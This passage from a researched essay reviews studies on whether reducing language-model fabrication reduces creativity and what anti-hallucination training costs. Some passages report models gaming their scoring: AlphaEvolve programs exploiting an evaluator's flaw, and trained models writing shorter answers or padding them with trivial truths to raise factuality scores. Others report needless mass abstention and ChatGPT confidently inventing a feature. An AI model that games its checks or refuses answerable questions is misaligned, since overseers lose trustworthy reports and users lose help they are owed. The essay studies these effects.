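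Llama-3.1-8B, a better example, scored 41.7 with the string alone, 57.5 with descriptions by Llama-3-8B, and 64.1 with accurate text from PubChem. PubChem's text gave the best average for five of the seven models, the string alone for one, and invented descriptions only for Falcon3-Mamba.

A chemist working on a new compound won't find it in a database, so the relevant comparison for her is with the string alone. In the main results, 12 of the 21 combinations of models and descriptions beat the string alone, which is weak evidence for adding a description that is probably wrong.

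It is also uncertain how much of each description was wrong. Yuan and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing the descriptions with text from MolT5, another language model, so a true statement about something MolT5 left out would lower the score. They also didn't test irrelevant text or descriptions of the wrong molecule, so the improvement could have come from the accurate parts of a description or from having more words in the prompt.

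They collected 18,872 "beneficial hallucinations", descriptions with which Falcon3-Mamba gave the right answer more confidently than it did with the string alone, MolT5's text or PubChem's. About 85 percent of these misdescribed the molecule's structure, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that they act as counterfactuals which help the model generalise. But their figures fit a simpler explanation. For the descriptions by Llama-3-8B, the share that counted as beneficial in each dataset closely follows how often the right answer was "no":

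| Dataset | Right answer is "no" | Descriptions counted as beneficial |
|---|---|---|
| HIV | 95.7% | 83.5% |
| ClinTox | 92.6% | 81.8% |
| Tox21 | 86.2% | 76.8% |
| SIDER | 48.3% | 44.8% |
| BBBP | 16.1% | 17.6% |

One would expect this pattern if the extra text mostly made Falcon3-Mamba more likely to answer "no", whatever the molecule. Descriptions from most of the other models roughly fit it, but those from ChemLLM, a chemistry model, do not. A general shift towards "no" would not change the ROC-AUC scores, which depend only on how the model ranks the molecules, but it would make the count of beneficial inventions nearly meaningless.

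In this experiment, the researchers knew that the descriptions were unreliable and could check the predictions against the right answers. A chemist with a new compound wouldn't have those answers until someone tested it in a laboratory.

### Programs that a computer can check

The most impressive results come from mathematics. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a system that pairs a language model with a program that scores the model's ideas. One of the problems it was used on is finding the largest possible cap set, which is a set of points with no three on a line. The points come from a grid in which every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, and lines may wrap around the edges. The largest cap set in two dimensions has four points. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions.

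In FunSearch, the model writes only a function that assigns a priority to each point, not the list of points itself. The researchers wrote a short program that starts with an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. A second program runs each candidate function, discards those that crash, take too long or return something invalid, and scores the rest by the size of the set. FunSearch then puts two of the better functions in a prompt, and the model writes another. After about a million attempts, FunSearch had found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before.

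A priority function doesn't assert anything, although defenders of confabulation like this example because Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that the scoring program guards against "confabulations and incorrect ideas". The surrounding program rejects any point that would complete a line, so even a poor function yields a valid cap set, just a small one. FunSearch benefits from a model that proposes many different things, most of which fail, and it would work just as well if the model marked each proposal as a guess.

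The researchers also learned from the model's proposals. They worked on a related number, the rate at which the largest cap sets grow as dimensions are added. Its best known lower bound was 2.2180, which FunSearch first raised to 2.2184. When the researchers read the program it had written, they noticed a symmetry that they could use to build larger sets. A later system, described in *X-evolve* (2025), searched for sets with this symmetry and raised the lower bound to 2.2203. The true value is at most 2.756.

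Searches like this need a check that is much easier than the problem. A cap set of 512 points contains 130,816 pairs, and for each pair exactly one other point would complete a line, so a computer can quickly check that none of those points is in the set. By contrast, the only way to check a guess at the title of an obscure dissertation is to look the title up, which makes the guess unnecessary. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that this kind of discovery is limited to fields that have evaluators, such as algorithms, proofs and code.

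The check also has to measure the right thing. Users of AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch, normally supply the evaluator (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that some of AlphaEvolve's programs got higher scores by returning an unexpected type of data that the evaluator scored incorrectly. A user who looked only at the scores would have mistaken these programs for improvements.

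Sui and colleagues also list the discovery of new proteins among the uses of hallucination, citing a 2021 paper by Anishchenko and colleagues on protein design by "deep network hallucination". That method resembles confabulation by language models mostly in name. The researchers began with random sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, then changed each sequence a little at a time and kept changes that led a structure-predicting network to predict a more definite shape. The output was a design for a new molecule, not a guess presented as fact in answer to a question. The researchers made some of the proteins in a laboratory to see whether they folded as predicted.

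### The feature that ChatGPT made up

Unlike in the studies above, where somebody knew that the content might be invented, nobody at the music company Soundslice knew this at first. Its website has a scanner that turns photographs of sheet music into notation that users can play back. In Holovaty (2025), *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, the developer Adrian Holovaty describes finding screenshots of ChatGPT conversations in the scanner's error logs. The screenshots contained ASCII tablature, a way of writing guitar music with typed characters. Soundslice had never supported this format.

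Holovaty was puzzled for weeks, until he tried ChatGPT himself. It told him to create a Soundslice account and import the tablature there to hear it. The company considered adding disclaimers but decided to build the feature, which had been near the bottom of his list of software he expected to write that year. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It* calls this "gaslight driven development".

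ChatGPT's claim that Soundslice could play tablature was a confabulation, and it mattered that ChatGPT stated it without hedging. If ChatGPT had said it wasn't sure, fewer people would probably have signed up to try the feature, and Holovaty might never have noticed the demand. The false claim sent customers to a company that was able to add the feature. Later users got a tool they wanted, and Soundslice got a steady stream of new accounts.

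ChatGPT's false claims led the first users to create accounts for a feature that didn't work. Holovaty says the claims made his company look bad, and he has mixed feelings about building features in response to misinformation. He doesn't say how many people used the importer afterwards. Soundslice discovered the problem only because the uploads failed and someone happened to read the error logs. It could also have learned what its customers wanted by asking them.

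Holovaty thought his company might be the first to build a feature that a chatbot had invented. It is hard to generalise from this case, because people usually don't write about the invented features that companies can't or won't build, even though users waste time looking for them.

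## Whether reducing fabrication reduces creativity

FunSearch needs a language model that keeps producing new ideas. If a model's new ideas and its made-up facts come from the same process, training it not to fabricate may also reduce its new ideas. Several papers claim that the two share a source. Experimental results are more mixed, partly because few experiments measure fabrication and creativity in the same models.

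### The claim that they share a source

Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective*, discuss a possible link between hallucination and creativity. As precedents from the history of science, they note that people at first dismissed Copernicus's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun as a factual error, and that Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin by accident. They also cite brain research suggesting that creative thinking recombines memories, and an interview in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, linked hallucination to creativity. They concede that research on the link is still limited.

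Neither precedent involved confabulation. Copernicus had astronomical reasons for his model, and Fleming noticed something real that he had not expected. The examples show that a rejected idea or an accident can be valuable, but an invented dissertation title is neither.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, give a more technical argument that starts with temperature, a setting that controls how readily a model picks less likely words. If one word is five times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is 25 times as likely at 0.5 and about 2.2 times as likely at 2. Raising the temperature therefore makes a story less predictable, but it also makes the model more likely to get a person's year of birth wrong.

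They express the trade-off as an equation:

A + α · C = κ

Here A is accuracy, C is creativity, α is the weight given to creativity, and κ is the model's total capacity. If κ is fixed, any gain in creativity must reduce accuracy. But Mohsin and colleagues assume that accuracy and creativity share a fixed budget, which is the point in dispute. They do not derive the equation, whereas it has been proved that a strictly valid generator must give up breadth.

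Mohsin and colleagues also argue that a model restricted to what its training data supports could never write anything new. This confuses new text with false text, since a sentence nobody has written before can state a well-known fact. They accept that in creative writing, where many continuations are valid, a model can sample widely without becoming less correct. Their real difficulty is that a fixed temperature applies both when the model invents a plot and when it states someone's birthday.

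In *Shakespearean Sparks*, He, Zhang and Cheng (2025) had Llama models answer trivia questions 50 times each, using only questions with at least three correct answers. Raising the temperature of an 8-billion-parameter model from 0.6 to 1.0 increased both its error rate and the number of distinct correct answers it gave, which they call creativity. That number counts only correct answers, so deleting the wrong ones afterwards wouldn't change it.

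Another benchmark, *CREATE* (Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues, 2026), also gives no credit for falsehoods. Models have to produce many different chains of facts between, for example, the racing driver Sebastian Vettel and a partner of Kelly Piquet. One chain goes through Max Verstappen, who drove for the same team as Vettel. Chains score higher when their links are specific and when they differ from one another, but a chain with a single false link scores nothing. Good conjectures that later turn out to be wrong therefore get no credit either, and many defenders of hallucination have conjectures in mind.

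### Having an idea without believing it

Oliver Bown, who studies creative uses of computers, objects that people are creative without getting their facts wrong. Bown's *“Hallucinating” AIs Sound Creative, but Let’s Not Celebrate Being Wrong* describes creativity as a search that combines generating ideas with evaluating them. In a brainstorming session, people try to come up with many ideas and evaluate them later, without having to mistake any of them for facts.

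Bown asked GPT-4 to complete the title of a 2004 paper by Keith Downing that begins "Development and the". It answered "Development and the Baldwin Effect: Evolution by Any Other Name?", but the subtitle was wrong. That title would be quite good as a suggestion for a new paper. Bown's other example is a supermarket app that invented recipes from customers' shopping, including an "aromatic water mix" that would have produced chlorine gas. The app was meant to produce novel recipes, but it still needed someone to reject the dangerous ones.

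Bown grants that creativity may benefit from suspending disbelief for a while. Jiang and colleagues want a "convergent phase" that removes harmful inventions after a "divergent phase" has produced them. So the two sides largely agree on how to use a model's inventions, but they differ on whether false assertion is part of creativity or just happens when evaluation is missing. If Bown is right, a developer could stop a model from presenting guesses as facts without stopping it from guessing.

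### Three methods with different effects

In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) tested three methods that other researchers had developed to reduce hallucination. They expected all three to make models less creative.

In chain of verification, the model drafts an answer and writes questions to check it. If the draft names an author, for instance, one question might be what else that person wrote. The model then answers the questions, turns the results into recommendations, and writes a final version.

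Decoding by contrasting layers, or DoLa, changes how a language model chooses each word. The model processes text through a stack of layers, and a program can read a prediction from an early layer as well as from the last. DoLa finds the early layer whose prediction differs most from the final one and favours words whose probability rose between the two. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Turkey, and an early layer gives Istanbul 40 percent and Ankara 5 percent, while the last layer gives Istanbul 40 percent and Ankara 30 percent. Ordinary decoding favours Istanbul, but DoLa favours Ankara because its probability has grown sixfold while Istanbul's has stayed the same.

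With retrieval, a search engine finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Banerjee and colleagues added the three best matches from a collection of programming tutorials, documentation and code.

They measured convergent creativity, which is solving a set problem correctly, and divergent creativity, which is producing unusual or varied ideas. One benchmark, NeoCoder, has 199 programming problems, each with about 30 human solutions. Successive prompts forbid more techniques, up to five. A program's divergent score is the share of its techniques that none of the human solutions used. The other benchmark, CS4, asks for stories that satisfy between 7 and 39 constraints. Its diversity score measures how rarely a story repeats sequences of two, three or four words.

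These were the changes in divergent creativity on NeoCoder, compared with the same model without the methods. Each range covers the results for different numbers of forbidden techniques.

| Model | Verification | Layer contrast | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | up to +12.5% | −2.5% to −1% | −3% to +1.5% |
| Llama 8B | +2% to +4% | −1% to −0.5% | down to −5% |
| Qwen-Coder 7B | +2% to +4% | −1% to −0.5% | −0.5% to +1.5% |
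| Mistral 7B | −3% to +2% | −2.5% to +3% | −2.5% to +2.5% |

A 70-billion-parameter Llama gained up to 3 percent with retrieval and lost at most 1 percent with layer contrast. On the stories, verification raised diversity by 5 to 8 percent for the two smaller Llama models and by about 2 percent for Mistral. Layer contrast lowered diversity by about 8 percent for Llama 1B and by 2 to 3 percent for the others. Banerjee and colleagues did not try retrieval on stories. None of the methods changed convergent creativity much.

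These are relative changes, so a 12.5 percent gain would raise a score of 20 to 22.5. Most of the changes are small. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that retrieval had no real effect, although it changed some scores by 3 to 5 percent. Layer contrast usually changed scores on the programming problems by less than that. The evidence that layer contrast reduces creativity is mainly the story results and the fact that most of the changes were negative.

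The metrics have problems too. NeoCoder's divergent score doesn't require the program to work, so a model can raise it by adding an unusual technique even if it breaks the solution. The story metric rewards original wording even when the plot is unoriginal, and it tends to favour shorter texts because longer ones repeat more phrases.

The biggest gap is that Banerjee and colleagues did not measure fabrication, relying instead on earlier work showing that the methods reduce it elsewhere. Because the stories were fiction, there was also little to fabricate. The study shows how three techniques affect performance on creative tasks, but not whether the models that fabricated less were also less creative.

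Even so, the opposite effects on creativity weaken the claim that fabrication and creativity share a source. If these methods work by suppressing the process that also produces ideas, verification should have reduced creativity too. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the checking questions led models to consider alternatives. They did not compare verification with asking for a second draft, so the extra round of writing might explain the gain in creativity.

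To investigate layer contrast further, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether its program would score as divergent. Probes on the early layers predicted this best, and DoLa subtracts those layers' predictions. When the researchers strengthened the five layers most closely linked to creativity and weakened the five least linked to it, divergent scores rose and convergent scores did not fall. The damage to creativity may therefore come from the way DoLa subtracts early layers' predictions. But the researchers didn't check whether the adjusted models made more things up, which is the most important question here.

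### Good ideas that count as hallucinations

Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?*, tried to measure useful and harmful inventions together. Their benchmark, HIC-Bench, has 100 open-ended tasks in ten fields, from quantum physics to social science. One task is to design a transport system that uses quantum levitation. Each model being tested gives ten short answers per task. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 then rate every answer from 1 to 5 for originality, feasibility and value, and mark whether it contains a hallucination.

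An answer counts as an "intelligent hallucination" if it scores at least 4 for originality, 4 for value and 3 for feasibility. A "defective hallucination" contains errors, contradicts scientific principles or fails to address the task. The overall score is 0.6 times the share of answers that are intelligent hallucinations plus 0.4 times the share that are neither kind. A model with no hallucinations of either kind would score 40 percent.

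Yang and colleagues compared several prompts. The strict one asks for ideas that are novel, valuable, feasible and logically rigorous. The relaxed one drops feasibility and rigour. Another version adds background facts to the strict prompt. Each cell gives the intelligent share followed by the defective share, in percent:

| Model | Strict | Strict with facts | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.6 / 1.2 | 49.0 / 0.2 | 71.1 / 0.3 |
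| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.4 / 3.2 | 9.8 / 2.2 | 22.2 / 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 9.6 / 1.3 | 7.9 / 0.1 | 18.6 / 0.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.9 / 5.0 | 1.7 / 3.5 | 8.3 / 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.0 / 1.7 | 4.8 / 1.3 | 10.4 / 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.2 / 8.7 | 4.7 / 5.8 | 6.3 / 4.5 |

The relaxed prompt produced more intelligent answers and fewer defective ones in all six models. Adding facts reduced both kinds, as did lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.4 in the five models where it can be changed. Asking a model to think step by step reduced defective answers in every model, while the share of intelligent answers rose in DeepSeek-V3, stayed the same in DeepSeek-R1 and fell slightly in the rest. Yang and colleagues reasonably conclude that reducing defective answers need not reduce innovation. The results also count against a fixed trade-off between the two, since changing the prompt improved both measures at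 once.

But the "intelligent hallucinations" need not be hallucinations. The definition doesn't require an answer to be false or unsupported, so a sound and original proposal qualifies. One example is a plan to put quantum levitation grids in roads so that vehicles hover above them. The plan isn't realistic yet, but an engineer who proposed it would not be fabricating anything. Some defective answers aren't fabrications either. When asked for a levitation technology, one model recommended working with local governments, which is merely irrelevant.

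The relaxed prompt also keeps the instruction to avoid "unsupported speculation", so it lets models be less practical but gives them no more freedom to make things up. The prompt with added facts tells models to rely mainly on those facts, which could by itself make their answers less original.

The shares of defective answers are based on small counts. Each figure covers 1,000 answers, so GPT-4o's drop from 1.3 to 0.5 percent is a drop from 13 defective answers to five. When people checked 600 answers about artificial intelligence, they agreed with 95.7 percent of the judges' "defective" labels and found that the judges had caught 88 percent of the defective answers. Both percentages are imprecise because the reviewers found only about 25 defective answers in all.

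Yang and colleagues raised the scores further by adding examples of good and bad answers to the prompt. With both the examples and the relaxed prompt, 21.1 percent of GPT-4o's answers were rated intelligent and 0.3 percent defective. They used the same kind of automatic rating to choose the examples and to grade the results, so some of the gain may come from the model learning which answers score well.

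### When every answer sounds the same

People who complain that chatbots are uncreative often mean that they keep giving similar answers. Post-training can cause this without any attempt to reduce fabrication. Suppose raters prefer one style of story opening 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent, and neither style is more truthful. A model trained to maximise their approval may learn to use the first style every time.

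*Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) cites *Understanding the effects of RLHF on LLM generalisation and diversity*, which found that learning from human feedback made output less varied than training on examples alone. It also cites a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser, who found that generative AI made individuals' work more creative but different people's work more alike. A writer can therefore be pleased with a chatbot's suggestion even if a publisher sees much the same idea from many other writers.

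Wadhwa and colleagues tried to solve the problem by changing the prompt. They asked models to be creative, to state several answers with their probabilities, or to give a different answer from before, but these techniques helped only a little.

An assistant may fabricate less and vary less than the base model it was built from, but this would not show that reducing fabrication reduced variety, because post-training changes many things at once. HIC-Bench offers a slightly better comparison because it also measures how similar a model's ten answers to one task are. Adding facts to the prompt made the answers more alike in all six models, but only by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

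### Training against unsupported claims

The most direct test is to train a model against fabrication and then see how well it writes. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) seem to have published the only such experiment, in *HARPO*. They trained a reward model to mark the parts of an answer that the source document doesn't support. They then trained small Qwen models to summarise documents and answer questions, to write creatively, or to do both.

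An answer with no marked passages earned one point, and any other answer lost points in proportion to how much of it was marked. In the HARPO method, an answer could earn a further reward for good writing only if it had no marked passages. Training began with 95 percent creative-writing prompts and ended with 5 percent. The results for Qwen3-4B were as follows:

| Extra training | Summaries with unsupported content | Creative writing | General tasks |
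|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.34% | 16.95 | 11.16 |
| Faithfulness only | 0.72% | 9.74 | 5.29 |
| Writing only | 24.31% | 43.35 | 11.45 |
| Both, with averaged rewards | 3.73% | 28.83 | 5.63 |
| Both, with HARPO | 1.08% | 27.54 | 12.35 |

Training for faithfulness alone cut the creative-writing score by 43 percent, but it also cut the score on general tasks by 53 percent, so the damage wasn't specific to creativity. The training covered only summaries and short factual answers, and the model's answers quickly became shorter. Training it on the same documents with a different reward would show how much of the loss came from the narrow range of tasks.

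HARPO improved both faithfulness and creative writing in all five models that Yu and colleagues tested, which ranged from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. A developer can evidently reduce unsupported content without making a model's writing worse. However, training for writing alone gave a much higher writing score than HARPO did, at 43.35. Reversing the order of the training data also favoured writing, with a score of 34.30, but left unsupported content in 9.64 percent of summaries, more than in the original model.

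Yu and colleagues ran each experiment once, and the reward model that guided the training also judged the summaries. A model could therefore have scored better partly by learning which errors the reward model misses. The experiments also targeted something narrower than confabulation. A summary that added a detail missing from the document counted as a failure even if the detail was true, and Yu and colleagues didn't test whether the models still invented birthdays when they had no document.

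No one seems to have published a similar training experiment on scientific hypotheses, where defenders of invention expect the greatest benefit. The closest study, Rodríguez Álvarez's *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect* (2026), tested ways of using models without training them. It had one model speculate freely about desalination and parliamentary deadlock while others criticised its ideas, searched the web and filtered the results over eight rounds. Across 180 runs, simply asking a model for hypotheses was among the weakest approaches on most measures. The full system was no better overall than having a model revise its own ideas, and self-revision produced the highest rate of hypotheses that were both well formed and unusual.

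A language model rated feasibility, and the novelty scores measured how much the wording differed from that of the simpler approaches, so these results are weak evidence of scientific merit. None of the approaches stopped the model from speculating. The benefit came from criticism and revision, which may also explain why chain of verification made Banerjee and colleagues' models more inventive.

A training experiment could help show whether penalising fabrication makes a model less creative, or whether only penalising conjecture does. Researchers could penalise one copy of a model for unsupported claims of fact but not for conjectures labelled as such, penalise a second copy for both, and leave a third alone. Specialists could then rate hypotheses from all three without knowing which copy wrote each one. If the first copy's hypotheses were rated as highly as the third's, penalising fabrication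 would not have made them worse. If only the second copy's were rated lower, the loss would come from penalising conjecture.

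## What training and steering against fabrication cost

Developers can reduce fabrication by training a model differently or by steering it, which means altering its internal activity while it runs. Besides reducing creativity, either method can make the model withhold answers it would have got right, include less in each answer, or perform worse at unrelated tasks such as mathematics. Most published measurements come from open models with at most 8 billion parameters. These store fewer facts than large models, so abstaining is more often the right response for them.

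### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

The simplest method is to train the model on questions it can't answer, each paired with the reply "I don't know". Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used one such method, R-Tuning, as a baseline for their own method. They had the model answer every training question 256 times. If it was wrong every time, they replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the model to imitate the answers in the data.

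R-Tuning reduced Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers, but also its correct ones. Without any documents to consult, the original model answered 22.7 percent of questions correctly and 61.4 percent wrongly, on average across four collections of factual questions. After R-Tuning, it answered 9.8 percent correctly and 11.3 percent wrongly, and abstained on the other 79 percent. Fine-tuning on the real answers instead, with no "I don't know" examples, made the model stop abstaining and raised its wrong answers to 78.7 percent. Wei and colleagues think this kind of fine-tuning teaches the model to produce facts it doesn't have.

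After R-Tuning, the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, also fell from 83.0 to 2.4 percent, and the model abstained on 91.3 percent of the problems. Fine-tuning without the "I don't know" examples cut accuracy too, to 16.3 percent. A version trained on the model's own written reasoning, including reasoning that ended in "I don't know", still solved 79.5 percent. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from training a model to copy bare answers without working them out, rather than from teaching it to abstain.

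### Separating wrong answers from abstentions

Newer methods use reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a grader scores each one. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

In TruthRL, a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Suppose the model tries a question eight times and gives two correct answers, five wrong answers and one abstention. The average score is −3/8. The abstention scores above average, so training makes it more likely, but the two correct answers are further above average and get a larger boost. If the grader gave −1 to everything except a correct answer, the abstention would score the same as a wrong answer.

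By this formula, an abstention scores above the group's average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. As the example shows, Wei and colleagues are not quite right that any group containing a correct answer discourages abstention. The reward in effect favors answering only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. This is the penalty rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests, with the threshold set at 50 percent.

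The researchers trained two models on CRAG, one of the four collections, and tested them on all four. Each cell below gives the average percentage of correct answers, then the average percentage of wrong ones. The rest are abstentions.

| Model | Original | R-Tuning | Right-or-wrong reward | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, from memory | 22.7 / 61.4 | 9.8 / 11.3 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |
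| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 | 37.7 / 35.6 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, from memory | 32.1 / 53.1 | 19.9 / 33.5 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 | 40.1 / 48.8 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |

Compared with the original models, those trained with TruthRL make far fewer errors and lose few correct answers, and Llama with documents gains some. But a developer could instead have trained the models for accuracy alone, using the right-or-wrong reward. Per 100 questions, TruthRL produces 6 to 10 fewer correct answers than that reward does, and 29 to 58 fewer wrong ones. Some of the lost correct answers would presumably have been lucky guesses, but they would still have been correct.

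The training does seem to teach the models something about what they know. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, Llama abstained 84.5 percent of the time after TruthRL, while the version trained with the right-or-wrong reward got nearly all of them wrong. TruthRL also preserved arithmetic ability, with a score of 84.6 percent on GSM8K. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, wrong answers on the four collections fell from 28.6 to 21.0 percent, while correct answers stayed at about 51 percent.

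Wei and colleagues also varied the points for abstaining. Answering pays only if the model's chance of being right, minus its chance of being wrong, is greater than those points, so each setting implies a different confidence threshold. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, with documents:

| Points for abstaining | Implied threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
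| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 25 to 50 percent avoids 7.5 errors per 100 questions and loses about one correct answer. Raising it from 50 to 75 percent avoids only 3.6 more errors and loses another 6 correct answers. As in the earlier example of a thousand questions, the first increase loses far fewer correct answers than the second.

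Training a model to be cautious can lose far more correct answers when the grader is bad. When the researchers replaced the language model that graded the answers with a simple set of rules, the trained model abstained on about 96 percent of questions and got essentially none right. Such rules presumably reject many correct answers because of their wording, and if nearly every attempt loses a point, the model scores best by always abstaining.

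### Rewarding answers that no document contradicts

A short answer is right or wrong, but a biography can contain 30 claims, some true and some false. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) developed a reward for answers of any length. Before training, they collected up to ten web pages for each prompt. During training, a search program picks the passages from those pages that are most relevant to the model's answer, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the answer contradicts them. The answer earns 0 if there is a contradiction and 1 if Qwen3-32B finds none.

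The grader is told to pass a claim if the passages neither support nor contradict it, so the reward penalises only claims that the passages contradict. If the model invented a birthday for someone obscure, it would earn full marks unless one of the pages gave the real date. The researchers' tests were stricter and required the retrieved text to support each claim in a long answer.

"I don't know" also earns 1, so a model that always abstained would get a perfect score. A penalty that grows as the model's outputs drift from the original model's discourages this. In the ideal case, training removes the wrong answers and leaves everything else in its original proportions. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 30 percent of the time, answers wrongly 60 percent and abstains 10 percent. Without the wrong answers, it would be right 75 percent of the time and abstain 25 percent.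 On a question it never gets right, it would always abstain.

Chen and colleagues compared this reward with several alternatives on Qwen3-8B. In the table, "quality" is a language model's rating of the whole answer, and "supported share" (VeriScore) is the percentage of its claims that the documents support. The preference method trains the model on pairs of its own answers, one more factual than the other. The chat score, from AlpacaEval, is how often a judge prefers the model's replies. The last column averages ten tests of chat, knowledge, reasoning and coding.

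| Training | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Chat score | Ten skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Imitating its most factual answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| Preference pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Reward for quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Reward for supported share | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Reward for no contradiction | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

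The no-contradiction reward reduced errors the most, and the average score on the ten skills rose slightly. Results were similar for the smaller Qwen3-4B. The share of wrong claims in its long answers fell from 66.2 to 37.7 percent, and its skill average slipped from 58.7 to 58.2. On this evidence, a developer can remove a large share of false claims with almost no loss of ability in mathematics or coding.

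The skill scores may be slightly inflated, because the researchers used the same tests to decide when to stop training. They also say that mathematics and coding were probably safe, since the training prompts had little to do with either. Open-ended chat was at greater risk, and the choice of reward mattered a great deal there. The table also shows that wrong claims in long answers increased when the reward was for general quality and not for factual accuracy. In one example, correcting a factual error in an answer raised its quality rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

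The loss of correct answers is easiest to see on short questions. On PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying fame, wrong answers fell from 71.2 to 26.8 percent of the total, while correct ones fell from about 20 to 18 percent. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, wrong answers fell from 50.0 to 28.3 percent and correct ones from about 49 to 44 percent. The model avoided about 18 errors on PopQA for each correct answer it lost, but fewer than five on GPQA. GPQA is multiple choice, so a guess is much more likely to be right, and abstaining loses more correct answers.

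The model could still give those lost answers. When Chen and colleagues told it to give its best guess every time, it got 20.6 percent right on PopQA and 48.8 percent on GPQA, slightly more than before training. A user who would rather have a doubtful answer than none could ask for one and would know it was a guess.

### Scoring well by saying less

A model can also raise its factuality score by making fewer claims. Suppose each claim in an answer has an 80 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. An answer with ten claims has only an 11 percent chance of being free of errors, while an answer with three has a 51 percent chance. Rewarding only error-free answers therefore strongly favors short answers, even if the model's individual claims are no more accurate.

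When Chen and colleagues trained one model with a weak penalty for drifting from the original, it gave very short, uninformative answers. Its rate of false claims fell, so a developer who measured only that rate would have considered the training a success, but its chat score fell too. Tripling the penalty solved the problem. They don't say which model this was, but their main run with Qwen3-8B used the weak penalty and kept its chat score, so the safe setting probably differs between models.

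Rewarding the share of supported claims removes the pressure to be brief, but models can then raise their score by adding obvious truths. If an answer makes four claims that are certainly true and six that each have a 60 percent chance of being true, on average 76 percent of its claims are true. Adding ten obvious truths raises that to 88 percent without making any of the doubtful claims more reliable. In the experiments, models trained this way produced more irrelevant facts and vague, indisputable statements, which explains why the chat score fell from 54.7 to 42.2.

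An all-or-nothing reward does not by itself prevent this. The chat score still fell when the researchers gave 1 point to answers that were more than half supported and 0 to the rest. It also fell when they had the grader rate factuality from 0 to 10, because the model learned to write in styles the grader favoured.

Removing claims does not always make an answer less useful, however. With the no-contradiction reward, the average biography by Qwen3-8B shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all of the reduction was in false claims. On average, 45.8 percent of the claims in a biography were still wrong, and counting claims treats a person's profession and their birthplace as equally important.

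### Stating a confidence

A model can also answer every question and say how likely each answer is to be right. This turns its answers into labelled guesses, with a number as the label. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to do this with a method they call RLCR. If the model states a confidence of *q*, between 0 and 1, the reward is

- 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer
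- −q² for a wrong answer

A correct answer at 90 percent confidence earns 0.99. A wrong one loses 0.81 at 90 percent confidence but only 0.01 at 10 percent.

If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the model earns the highest average reward, p², by stating its confidence as exactly *p*. Because p² rises with *p*, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and honestly stating that probability.

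Without the point for being correct, a model could get a perfect score of 0 by writing something certainly wrong and stating zero confidence in it, whereas an honest answer with a 60 percent chance of being right would average −0.24. With the point, the honest answer averages 0.36 and the deliberate mistake still gets 0. The form of the penalty also matters. Under the logarithmic score, a common alternative, the same honest answer would average −0.07 even with the point, so the deliberate mistake would still score higher.

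Damani and colleagues trained the model on questions that come with a set of paragraphs, and removed some of the paragraphs needed for the answer. With RLCR, the model got 62.1 percent right, nearly as many as the 63.0 percent with an ordinary reward for correct answers, and well above the base model's 39.7 percent. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 3 percentage points with RLCR, compared with 37 with the ordinary reward.

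The stated confidence was less reliable on six other sets of questions, where the gap was 21 points with RLCR and 46 with the ordinary reward. Accuracy was slightly higher with RLCR. A model with a small gap can still have trouble telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Given one of each, the RLCR model put more confidence in the right one only about 69 percent of the time, where chance would be 50 percent. A developer who hid every answer below a certain confidence would therefore hide many correct ones.

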